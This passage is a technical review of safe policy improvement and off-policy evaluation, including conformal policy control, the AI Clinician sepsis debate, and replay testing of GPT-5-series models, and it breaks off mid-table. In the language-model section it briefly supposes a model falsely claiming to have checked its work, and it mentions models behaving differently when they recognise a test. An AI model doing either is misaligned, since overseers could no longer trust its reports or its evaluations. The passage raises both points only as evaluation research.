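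Trust region policy optimisation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies in the states the old policy visits. Its theory guarantees average improvement for small enough steps. Steps that small make training very slow, so the practical algorithm takes larger ones, which the proof doesn't cover. Its successor, proximal policy optimisation, caps the ratio of new to old action probabilities in its training objective, but this only removes the incentive to exceed the cap, so the trained policy can still exceed it.

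*Conformal Policy Control* points out a practical problem with all such limits. The user wants a harm rate below α but has to set a KL penalty or a step size, and there is no rule for converting α into either. People usually find the setting by trial and error, which means running policies that may be unsafe.

### Changing only what the logs cover

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) lets the policy move a long way, but only where there is enough data. Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes published it in 2019. The user sets a minimum count N. If the logs contain a state and action fewer than N times, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old policy did. Elsewhere it may choose whatever looks best. For one decision, the change in the harm rate is then

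$$R(\pi)-R(b)=\mathbb{E}_s\sum_{a:\,n(s,a)\ge N}\big[\pi(a|s)-b(a|s)\big]h(s,a),$$

where n(s,a) is the count. Rare pairs drop out because both policies treat them alike, so nobody has to know how harmful they are.

With probability at least 1−δ, the new policy performs at most slightly worse on average than the old one. The allowed shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, and the algorithm requires the old policy's probabilities. The logs don't need to cover everything, since the new policy copies the old one where they contain little data.

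For rare harms, N has to be very large. Suppose the old policy took an action 1% of the time in some state, and 100 recorded uses did no harm. With N = 100, SPIBB lets the new policy take that action every time, so the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 100. The 3/n rule shows only that the action does harm in less than 3% of uses. To show that it does harm in less than one in a million uses, N would have to be about three million.

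Pessimistic offline learning uses uncertainty in place of a fixed count. It computes a lower limit on the performance of each policy and picks the policy whose lower limit is highest. Write V for true performance, L for the lower limit and π′ for any other policy. If all the lower limits are valid at once, then

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi')\;=\;V(\pi')-\big[V(\pi')-L(\pi')\big].$$

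The chosen policy is therefore at most a little worse than any policy whose performance can be estimated precisely from the logs. The logs have to cover only that one policy, a much weaker condition than concentrability, which requires them to cover every policy. The old policy always meets the weaker condition if there are enough logs, since it produced them.

The same argument works for harm if the method picks the policy with the lowest upper limit on harm. A method that is pessimistic only about reward can still choose a harmful policy. Versions for neural networks, such as conservative Q-learning, usually lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the logs. The user tunes how much to lower it, so the lowered value isn't a limit with a known error probability.

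*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) lets the reference policy change over time. Its algorithm is for one-decision problems such as ranking search results. It keeps training a candidate policy on the current policy's logs, and switches to the candidate when the lower bound on the candidate's performance reaches the upper bound on the current policy's. The new policy then collects the data, so the logs come to include actions the old policy seldom took.

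Jagerman and colleagues define safety as performing no worse than the production system, which sets no absolute limit on harm. Their proof limits the chance of a bad switch at any one time to 2δ, or 10% in their experiments, but it doesn't limit the chance over a whole run, in which the algorithm considers switching after every record. The proof also relies on bounds meant for a policy fixed in advance, but the algorithm trains the candidate policy on the same records used to evaluate it.

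### Letting the data set the cap

In conformal policy control, the user sets the tolerance α, and records from the safe policy determine the cap. The method can move an unsafe policy back towards the safe one until it is acceptable, whereas a Seldonian test can only approve or reject a finished policy. The method treats each output, such as a dose or a whole molecular sequence, as one decision.

First, the safe policy runs, and the operator records its actions and any harm. The operator splits the records into a training set and a calibration set, and uses the training set to produce an optimised policy π by any method. For each cap β, the constrained policy is

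$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a|s)=\frac{\min\big(\pi(a|s),\;\beta\,b(a|s)\big)}{\psi(\beta)},$$

where ψ(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because ψ(β) is at most 1, dividing by it raises the true cap to β/ψ(β).

For example, suppose a safe policy gives a higher dose of a drug to 1% of patients, and an optimised policy would give it to 90%. With β = 10, the two terms in the numerator are 0.1 for the higher dose and 0.1 for the lower one, so ψ is 0.2 and half of the patients get the higher dose. That is 50 times as many as under the safe policy. The harm rate can therefore rise by much more than a factor of β, but the method accounts for this by using the final probabilities in its calculations.

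The method then searches for a cap, β, starting with the smallest value, which gives back the safe policy, and working upwards. At each β, it reweights the calibration records to match the constrained policy, adds one imaginary record with the worst possible harm score and the largest possible weight, and computes the average harm. The search stops when this average first exceeds α and returns the previous β.

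Self-normalised weights alone give an estimate of 0% whenever the logs record no harm, and the imaginary record corrects this. The table continues the dosing example, with 1,000 harmless calibration records, 10 of them for the higher dose.

| β | Patients given the higher dose | Estimated harm rate from clean records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 90 | 90% | 8.3% |

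With α = 1%, the method would select β = 1 and give the higher dose to 9.1% of patients. Even the safe policy passes only if α is at least about 1/n, so setting α to one in a million would require about a million clean records.

The search tries values of β in increasing order because the estimated harm can fall and rise again as β grows. Choosing the largest β that passes would favour values whose estimates are low by luck. Conformal risk control, which this method extends, avoids the problem by assuming that a safer setting never increases the harm.

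At deployment, the operator uses rejection sampling. The operator draws an action from the optimised policy, keeps it with probability min(1, β·b/π), and otherwise draws again. With β = 10, the operator keeps every draw of the lower dose and one in nine draws of the higher dose, so each patient takes about five draws. This gives the right proportions without calculating ψ, which can be impossible when the action is a long sequence.

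### What the conformal guarantee covers

For harm scores between 0 and 1, the theorem in *Conformal Policy Control* limits the expected harm of the next decision to

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

ε is the proportional change in the chosen β when one record replaces another. The theorem takes ε as given. Suppose each β in the search is double the one before, and replacing a record moves the choice by one place 5% of the time. Then ε is 5%, and with α = 1% the limit is about 6%. A finer search or more data can make ε smaller.

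The limit applies to harm averaged over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to a harmful policy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration records are for the higher dose, which harms 2% of the patients who get it. There is a 13% chance that none of those 100 patients was harmed. If the other records show no harm either, the estimate for the fully optimised policy is 0.9%. The method then approves the policy at α = 1%, although its true harm rate is at least 1.8%.

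When the method is used repeatedly, the records after the first round come from several policies, each of which depends on the results of earlier rounds. This is called feedback covariate shift. The records are no longer independent, and the right weight for a record is the probability that it came last, given the set of records but not their order. Computing this exactly means considering every order, and 21 records have about 5 × 10¹⁹ possible orders. The theorem covers only exact weights, but in practice the method treats all past records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies and estimates the largest weight from a sample.

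### Three tests of conformal policy control

The first experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* tests the search procedure without changing the policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The procedure then chose a confidence threshold below which to delete claims. Harm was the share of the remaining claims that a reference answer didn't support.

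A stricter threshold can raise the share of claims that are false. If an answer has four claims and only the most confident one is false, deleting the others one by one raises the false share from 25% to 33%, then 50%, then 100%. For 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the procedure kept the average false share at or below the target. It also retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods.

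The second experiment did change the policy. A learning program chose which records to label next in datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It was more likely to choose records with uncertain predictions, and the experimenters had made unusual records likely to break a constraint. Each run started with 48 records and added 10. The method controlled violations at the 20% tolerance while the program's prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended lower than without the restriction.

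In the third, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing proteins. Some sequences were infeasible, like proteins that a cell can't produce. Over 20 rounds of training without a cap, the infeasible share rose to more than 80%. The cap limited this share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

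These results support the idea that a cap can help learning as well as safety. But the two experiments that changed the policy used tolerances of 20% or more, so they provide little evidence about rare harms.

### Seeking a high-probability guarantee

Guo and colleagues seek the high-probability guarantee. Their method starts with a finite list of candidate policies and estimates the harm rate of each. It then estimates a margin q that, with probability 1−δ, is at least as large as the worst underestimate on the list. Any candidate whose estimate plus q is at most α may run, and if none qualifies, the safe policy runs instead. Because q covers the whole list, choosing the qualifying candidate that looks best doesn't weaken the guarantee. A union bound gives the same protection but usually needs a wider margin, because it doesn't account for the correlation between the errors of similar candidates.

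To approximate the weights, they build a table with a row for each policy and a column for each record, and fill it with the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. They rescale the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1, and then read the weights from the last row. To find q, they multiply each record's contribution to the error by a random number from a bell curve, note the largest total error across the candidates, and repeat this many times.

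The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the error probability approaches δ or less as records accumulate. It requires every policy to give every action at least some minimum probability, and the policies that collect the data to stabilize over time. It applies to each round separately, so with δ = 10%, a system that runs for 20 rounds could break its limit in about two of them.

The approximation can be checked on clean logs. Like conformal policy control, the method adds an imaginary record with the worst score so that the error bar doesn't shrink to zero. For a policy tested on its own n clean records at δ = 5%, the formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate of about 2.6/n, whereas the exact limit is 3/n. A policy with a harm rate of 2.6/n has a 7% chance of producing n clean records, so the true error rate can be slightly above 5%.

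In the dosing example with 10,000 clean records, the upper limit for the fully optimised policy is about 2.4%, so the method would usually reject that policy at α = 1%. However, Guo and colleagues draw the imaginary record's action from the candidate policy instead of using the largest possible weight. One time in ten, that draw gives the imaginary patient the lower dose, so the record has almost no weight and the method approves the policy.

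They tested the method on three problems in which the policy changed:

| Task | Harm | α | δ | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Share of cancers missed | 4% | 10% | 500 |
| Choosing one of six stocks | Chance of picking the worst one | 10% | 10% | 500 |
| Safety questions for a language model | Share of answers that are wrong | 10% | 20% | 200 |

The method had the lowest harm rate of those compared on all three tasks, and it met the tolerance about as often as intended. The language-model test replayed a fixed series of 11 training checkpoints, so earlier results never influenced later policies. The model could also decline to answer, and a policy that always declined counted as meeting the limit.

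Guo and colleagues also repeated the medical test with 1,000 random splits of the data and δ = 20%. The procedure from *Conformal Policy Control* exceeded the tolerance more often than a high-probability guarantee would allow, as expected of a method that controls only the average. An older method with a finite-sample guarantee met the limit but deleted many more true claims.

### Guarantees about one person

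Other conformal methods predict the next outcome instead of bounding a policy's harm rate. Conformal off-policy prediction gives a range that should contain the next outcome under a new policy with, say, 90% probability. Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq and colleagues developed a version for one-decision problems in 2022, and others have extended it to problems with many decisions. The method records how far past outcomes fell from a model's predictions, reweights these errors to match the new policy, and makes the range wide enough to cover the required share of the reweighted errors.

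Taufiq and colleagues' weights depend on how likely each outcome is under the two policies. An analyst has to estimate these likelihoods, so the guarantee is exact only if the estimates are exact. A 90% range also doesn't limit how bad the worst 10% of outcomes can be. Even without reweighting, an analyst needs at least 999 records to get a finite limit that holds for 99.9% of cases. The guarantee applies to a policy fixed in advance, so an analyst who compares the ranges for several policies and picks the best one loses the guarantee.

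Jin and Egami choose a policy, using no treatment as the reference. Outcomes are either good or bad. The records can't show directly whom treatment leaves worse off, but they can rule out harm for some people. A treated person who did well was not harmed, and an untreated person who did badly would not have been harmed by treatment. Among similar people, the share harmed therefore can't exceed either the share who do badly when treated or the share who do well when untreated. If 95% do well with treatment and 40% do well without it, treatment harms at most 5%.

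The method uses whichever of these two groups gives the tighter limit as a stand-in for the people who would be harmed. It scores each new person and compares that score with the scores in the group. This gives a p-value, which measures how compatible the data are with the idea that treatment would harm this person. The policy treats the person only if the p-value is at most α.

In a randomised experiment, this keeps the chance that a new person is both treated and harmed at or below α, for any number of records and however poor the outcome model is. With records from ordinary practice, the guarantee is only asymptotic and holds if either the model of outcomes or the model of who gets treated is accurate. The policy can move a long way from treating nobody because randomisation ensures that the data cover both treatment and non-treatment.

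The guarantee limits the share of all people who are harmed, rather than the share of treated people. With α = 5%, a policy that treats 10% of people could harm half of those it treats. Jin and Egami note that treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the limit, so they judge methods by how much good they do within it. They prove that their method approaches the best possible result if the outcome models become accurate.

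### What the guarantees take for granted

All of these methods assume that the world stays the same. Feedback covariate shift covers only changes in the data that the policies cause by choosing different actions. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends recalibrating if the mix of cases starts to change.

Most of them also need the probability of each action under both policies. Without the old policy's probabilities, even limiting how far the new policy moves from the old one is hard.

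An absolute limit on harm also depends on a reference policy already known to be safe, unless the reference is no treatment. A loose α makes such a policy easier to find, but someone must still show that it is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without harm. If the reference policy is more dangerous than people think, a ratio cap allows a multiple of its higher rate of harm, and methods that fall back on it are falling back on an unsafe policy. Certified training sets avoid the need for a safe reference policy, but they don't limit how the trained policy behaves.

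The conformal methods here mostly treat each case as a single decision. With rejection sampling, an operator can then discard a proposed dose or a finished paragraph before anyone acts on it. But a robot halfway down a flight of stairs can't undo the steps it has already taken, so the operator has to either apply the cap at each step and let it compound, or keep a running budget for the whole episode.

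## How have these methods done when the policy was then run?

Off-policy estimates have often been close to the truth when the new policy resembled the one that produced the logs, and often far off otherwise. Researchers check them by estimating a policy's performance from logs, running the policy, and comparing the two results. Most of these checks use simulators and measure average performance, so they provide little evidence about whether limits on rare harm hold. There is even less evidence from medicine. No published trial has yet measured whether more patients survive under the best-known example, a policy for treating sepsis.

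### Two large benchmarks

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to the car-racing video game Enduro. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true average score. Some estimators were versions of importance sampling. Others, called direct methods, predicted the score from a fitted model or value function. Hybrids, such as doubly robust estimators, combined the two.

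No estimator was consistently best. Voloshin and colleagues counted how often each one came within 10% of the best result. MAGIC, a hybrid, did so in 30% of tests when they paired it with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), a direct method that estimates the value function by repeated regression. FQE alone did so in 23.7% of tests, and the version of importance sampling they recommend did so in 4.7%. Hybrids sometimes did worse than simple direct methods, for example when the environment was random or the behaviour policy was unknown.

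The difference between the old and new policies could matter more than the length of the episodes. Voloshin and colleagues started with short episodes and similar policies, then raised the largest possible importance weight by the same amount in two ways. Lengthening the episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while making the policies less similar made them about 100 times less accurate. In Enduro, where episodes last 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat the naive guess that the new policy would score the same as the old one.

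In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) used harder tasks, mostly with simulated robots. Each task had between 10 and 96 target policies, and they ran each policy at least 1,000 times. In one group of tasks, the logs were varied and the target policies had been trained on those same logs. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings there was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. It fell to 0.25 in the other group, where many of the logs were narrow and the policies had been trained elsewhere.

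FQE and learned models of the environment did much better than importance sampling and density ratios on the varied logs. On the other logs, FQE still had the lowest error, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimators ranked the policies better. Importance sampling was at a disadvantage throughout because Fu and colleagues withheld the behaviour policy's action probabilities and estimated them from the logs. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) later used the true probabilities and a more varied set of policies.

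On some tasks, one version of FQE greatly overestimated poor policies, which is the most dangerous kind of error. *NeoRL* (2021) similarly reports that FQE estimates tend to become extremely large. On one dataset from a simulated walking robot, the policy that FQE rated highest had an average true score of 0.057, worse than the 0.324 expected from picking a candidate policy at random.

Both benchmarks measure errors in average scores, and neither tests a safety guarantee. A harm that occurs in 0.1% of episodes would usually have little effect on an average, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 episodes would include no example of it.

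### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 add

*STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses similar tests on simulated robots, running ten target policies per task to find their true scores. It then measures each method's error, how well it ranks the policies, and how much worse its top choice is than the best policy.

Several newer papers argue that a method can rank policies well even if its estimates are wrong. *DT²* (2026) chooses FQE partly because of its results in the two large benchmarks. It acknowledges that FQE can be biased for policies unlike those in the logs, but expects much of the bias to cancel when two policies are compared. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) points out that a model that underestimates every policy's value by the same amount still ranks the policies correctly.

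The errors don't always cancel. For example, FQE gives inflated scores to poor policies. Adding candidates also makes it more likely that one of them has an unusually favourable error. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* therefore uses the model only to decide which comparisons to make first, and rules out policies using only held-out real outcomes. It found that even when errors cancel on average, less real testing may not be needed. A correct ranking also can't show that a policy is safe, since the best of ten policies may still have a harm rate above α.

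Doubly robust estimators have done well in some newer tests. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) studies policies that choose between software tools. It compares estimates from logs with the results of resetting the same tasks and running each policy on them. The table gives the average error in four of its nine conditions.

| Condition | Direct model | Importance sampling | Self-normalised importance sampling | Doubly robust |
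|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.0019 | 0.0413 | 0.0261 | 0.0010 |
| Little exploration in the logs | 0.0517 | 0.0731 | 0.0406 | 0.0328 |
| Few records | 0.0590 | 0.0221 | 0.0201 | 0.0148 |
| Shifted conditions | 0.0772 | 0.0240 | 0.0210 | 0.0187 |

The doubly robust estimator had the lowest error in all nine conditions, although a separate control experiment reversed the order in one setting. The direct model was excellent on clean data but the worst of the four when conditions shifted. In the one condition with incomplete coverage, the doubly robust estimator's average error was only 0.0078 across the 25 cases in which the logs could identify the policy's value, compared with 35 cases in every other condition. This average doesn't measure error for the policies that the logs couldn't evaluate.

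*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) considers how to choose which k people should receive a treatment. On data where the outcome of every possible choice was known, direct and doubly robust methods had typical errors of about 3%, compared with 5.7% for importance sampling. The paper also confirms that testing a policy on the data used to choose it gives overly optimistic estimates. The only remedy that worked was to use separate data for choosing and testing the policy. Splitting the data only when fitting the supporting models made the estimates even more optimistic.

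### How often did the intervals contain the truth?

The measured record for intervals is mixed, as the tests of Hanna and colleagues' bootstrap bounds and of CoinDICE showed.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq and colleagues, 2022) used simulated one-decision problems to test ranges that should contain a new person's outcome 90% of the time. Ranges computed without adjusting for the change of policy met that target when the policy stayed the same, but contained the outcome less often the more the new policy differed from the old one. Reweighted ranges stayed at the intended 90% and became wider as the policies diverged.

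Many of the encouraging results come from policies that were closely related to the behaviour policy. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, point out that an early test of high-confidence bounds used a target policy close to the behaviour policy, and that tests of the doubly robust estimator used mixtures of the two. A policy learned freely from logs can differ far more from the behaviour policy. They also note that most research on learning from logs still measures the finished policy by running it in the environment or a simulator, which isn't possible for a user who has no safe way to test it.

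### Offline estimates and live experiments

Websites can easily check an offline estimate by running the new policy on some of their visitors. In 2011, Lihong Li and colleagues did this with news recommendations on Yahoo's front page. The site had shown randomly chosen articles to some visitors. To evaluate a new policy, they kept only the visits in which the policy would have picked the article shown, and calculated the click rate from those. The results closely matched the click rates in live tests.

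This problem was close to ideal for off-policy evaluation, with one decision per visit, random logs and a common outcome. With 20 articles, about one visit in 20 matches the policy's choice and is usable. But if the site shows an ordered list of five articles out of 20, there are about 1.9 million possible lists, and hardly any visits will match. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) notes that methods designed for lists don't need an exact match but still require plenty of randomness in the logs.

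*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2021) lets outside researchers make similar checks. It provides logs from a fashion-shopping site that ran two recommendation policies at the same time. A researcher can estimate one policy's click rate from the other policy's logs, then compare the estimate with the actual rate.

A live experiment also gives a noisy estimate. If 0.4% of visitors click, a test on 100,000 visitors measures the click rate only to within about 10% of its value, so an offline estimate that is wrong by 5% could easily pass. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found the same problem when it compared methods with a reference value that was itself an estimate. The measured errors rose by 48–114%, several times the differences between the methods, so most of the measured error came from the reference. Testing for rare harms would require a far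 larger live experiment.

### Treating sepsis from intensive-care records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about the doses. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used hospital records to learn a dosing policy called the AI Clinician (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*).

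The policy learned from data on 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Every four hours, it assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of five dose levels for each of two treatments, which makes 25 possible combinations. In training, a patient who survived for 90 days counted as +100 and one who died as −100.

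Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system's decisions matched or were better than the doctors' 98% of the time. That figure came from past records, and no patient had been treated on the policy's advice.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how little such records can reveal. The co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal of the AI Clinician team. The group took the records of 19,275 patients, set aside 3,855 for testing, and learned a similar policy from the rest. The policy always recommends one treatment in each state, so importance sampling could use only the test patients whose doctors happened to choose that treatment at every step, an average of 25 patients.

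Those 25 patients weren't typical, since their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. If they had been typical and had all survived, the 3/n rule would still only have ruled out death rates above about 12%. Even a policy of always making the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

The estimates were also inconsistent. One version of importance sampling rated never giving either treatment above both the learned policy and the doctors' decisions. The only patients whose care matched that policy had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. A doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but it relied on a model that predicted far too high a score for that policy, about 70, when saving every patient would score only about 50 for stays of average length.

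Small modelling choices changed the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states with a clustering algorithm that starts from random positions. When they reran the clustering four times, the new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Choosing at random from the 25 treatments would give 4% agreement.

Other researchers had used a simpler check, plotting the death rate against the difference between the doctors' dose and the policy's. The death rate was lowest where the two doses matched, which seemed to support the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Doctors give sicker patients higher doses, and sicker patients die more often, so the pattern can appear no matter how bad the policy is.

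Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the AI Clinician. They noticed that in the original results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They argued that importance sampling can leave a policy largely untested on difficult cases, because it gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors chose differently from the policy.

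In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that their work was a proof of concept and that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used different data and a different model, and that one patient's treatment proves little. They accepted that the no-drug policy scored well because its matched patients were healthier, but denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, since on average it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

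That answer shows that the AI Clinician does more than withhold treatment. But the patients whose treatment matched its advice may still have been atypical, as they were in Gottesman and colleagues' similar study.

Komorowski and colleagues also said that they restricted the policy to fairly common treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This makes highly unusual recommendations less likely, but if doctors agreed with the policy only 5% of the time at each decision, almost no patients would have received treatment that matched it over a long sequence of decisions.

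As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient histories and predicted a death rate of 22.47%, when the actual rate was 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatment, and a model that predicts the results of that treatment accurately can still be wrong about the new policy. They acknowledged that their confidence interval might be biased, and said that doctors should not use the system until it had been tested prospectively, on new patients as they arrive.

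The team has since taken some steps in that direction. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards and assessed the AI Clinician against them in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Researchers also showed off-duty doctors its recommendations based on batches of recent patient data, and tested how its advice affected prescribing in 24 patient scenarios. None of these studies could show whether following the advice saves lives.

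ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to test whether running the system in real time at the bedside is feasible, with 64 participants in four intensive-care units, before a large randomised trial. The registry entry, last updated in February 2023, gave June 2023 as the planned finish and now lists the study's status as unknown. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review from June 2026, still lists a lack of prospective outcome studies among the main limitations of AI models for sepsis.

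### When the policy meets new patients

A policy can also fail after extensive direct testing if circumstances change. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simulated diabetes patients. Eight algorithms, all designed to respect safety limits, learned by interacting with a simulated patient, whereas the 2019 insulin experiment involved learning from logs. Each algorithm produced nine policies, one for each combination of three age groups and three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one.

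Each policy was learned from a single patient's data. Kwon and colleagues then ran it on nine other patients whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently, and extended the simulations from one day to seven. Their main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms averaged more than 80% time in range and kept a clinical risk score below 5. On the new patients, all seven missed both targets, and their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth algorithm did badly on both groups.

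The policies stayed the same, so this is mainly a change in the environment, which importance weights can't correct. More data from the training patient wouldn't have helped either.

Kwon and colleagues improved the results by adding a filter that runs alongside the policies, without retraining them. The filter takes the policy's most likely actions, forecasts the patient's glucose after each one, and makes an action less likely if its forecast leaves a safe range. Below 60 milligrams per decilitre, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. The table shows the average gain in time in range, in percentage points, for two of the stronger algorithms and for all eight.

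| Patients | CPO | PPO-Lag | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Type 2 with a pump | 13.5 | 14.2 | 7.8 |
| Type 2 without a pump | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The headline gains of 13–14% therefore apply to type 2 patients with pumps. Among type 2 patients without pumps, the filter made glucose levels more variable with three of the eight algorithms, even though time in range improved. A simpler filter with fixed rules often did worse than no filter, because large insulin corrections pushed glucose too low and the meals that followed pushed it back up.

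The forecasting model adapts to each patient using some of that patient's recent readings, which give the filter information about the new setting that the original training data lacked.

Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealised filter that blocks unsafe actions outright. For example, if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than a set margin at most 5% of the time, any action the filter allows has at most a 5% chance of causing low blood sugar within the forecast period. The working filter only makes risky actions less likely, and it pauses its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80. The guarantee also depends on the forecasts being reliable for the new patient, and they warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

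## Do these guarantees carry over to language models and agents?

The guarantees carry over well to a language model's reply to a single prompt. Before release, developers can have a new model answer logged prompts and count the harmful replies. The guarantees are much weaker for later turns of a conversation, for agents that use tools or interact with each other, and for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

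### What is easier and what is harder

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action, π(a|s) is the product of the response's token probabilities. Developers know these action probabilities exactly, unlike analysts of hospital records. They can also generate new responses easily, and a dangerous response harms nobody if it stays on the company's servers.

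Reweighting logged responses is harder because responses are long. By the exponential rule for importance sampling, if a new model is 5 nats from the old one over a whole response, each useful response requires about e⁵, or 150, logged ones. A 1,000-token response reaches 5 nats if the models differ by only 0.005 nats per token. At 0.05 nats per token, the total is 50 nats and each useful response requires about 5 × 10²¹ logged ones, which would take 14 billion years to collect at a billion responses a day.

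Similar arithmetic applies to post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Suppose post-training restricts a model to a type of response that made up one in 150 of its earlier outputs, without changing the relative probabilities of responses within that type. The new model is then ln 150, or about 5 nats, from the old one.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses. It shows that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of both post-training and best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. For example, 1,000 draws have a 63% chance of including a good response if such responses have a probability of one in 1,000, but almost no chance if the probability is one in a billion. The paper also shows that ordinary next-token training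 tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage generalises faster than the usual measure of prediction error.

Best-of-N also has a ratio cap. It picks one of N draws from the old model, so no response can become more than N times as likely. If the old model responds harmfully to one prompt in a million, best-of-16 does so for at most 16 in a million, however bad the scoring is. Training the model itself gives no such cap, and the usual KL penalty limits rare harms much less tightly. Good coverage of high-quality responses doesn't help either, since a safety test needs examples of the harmful responses the new model will give.

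### Replaying logged conversations

In replay testing, a developer removes the old model's last response from each logged conversation and has the new model write a replacement. This test is on-policy for the first reply in a conversation, because no model influenced the user's opening prompt and the new model writes the reply. It therefore needs no importance weights. If users send the same mix of prompts after release, 100,000 harmless first replies put an upper bound of 0.003% on the harm rate for first replies.

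A later reply follows a history that the old model helped to produce. If x₁ and x₂ are the user's messages and y₁ and y₂ are the replies, replaying the second reply samples from

$$p(x_1)\,b(y_1|x_1)\,p(x_2|x_1,y_1)\,\pi(y_2|x_1,y_1,x_2).$$

In real use, the new model would also write the first reply, so π would replace b. The replay tests the new model only in situations the old model reached. The same problem arises when a copied policy is known to have low error only on the expert's states.

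For example, suppose the new model falsely claims to have checked its work in 2% of first replies, while the old model did so in 0.1%. Suppose also that users always ask about the check, and that the new model then repeats the false claim half the time. The new model will repeat the claim in 1% of real conversations, but replaying only the second replies in the old model's logs will give an estimate of 0.05%. More logs won't correct this. Reweighting the first replies would correct it in principle, but would bring back the exponential loss of data. A simulated user would let the new model write every reply, but errors in the simulation could bias the estimate.

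### How well did replay predict rates after release?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested replay on OpenAI's GPT-5-series models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They picked user messages at random, regenerated the next response with the newer model, and had another model label it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of responses with each label to forecast its rate after release. Once the newer model was released, they applied the same labels to real conversations with it.

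OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts for three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easier to get here because some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

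The table shows five of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
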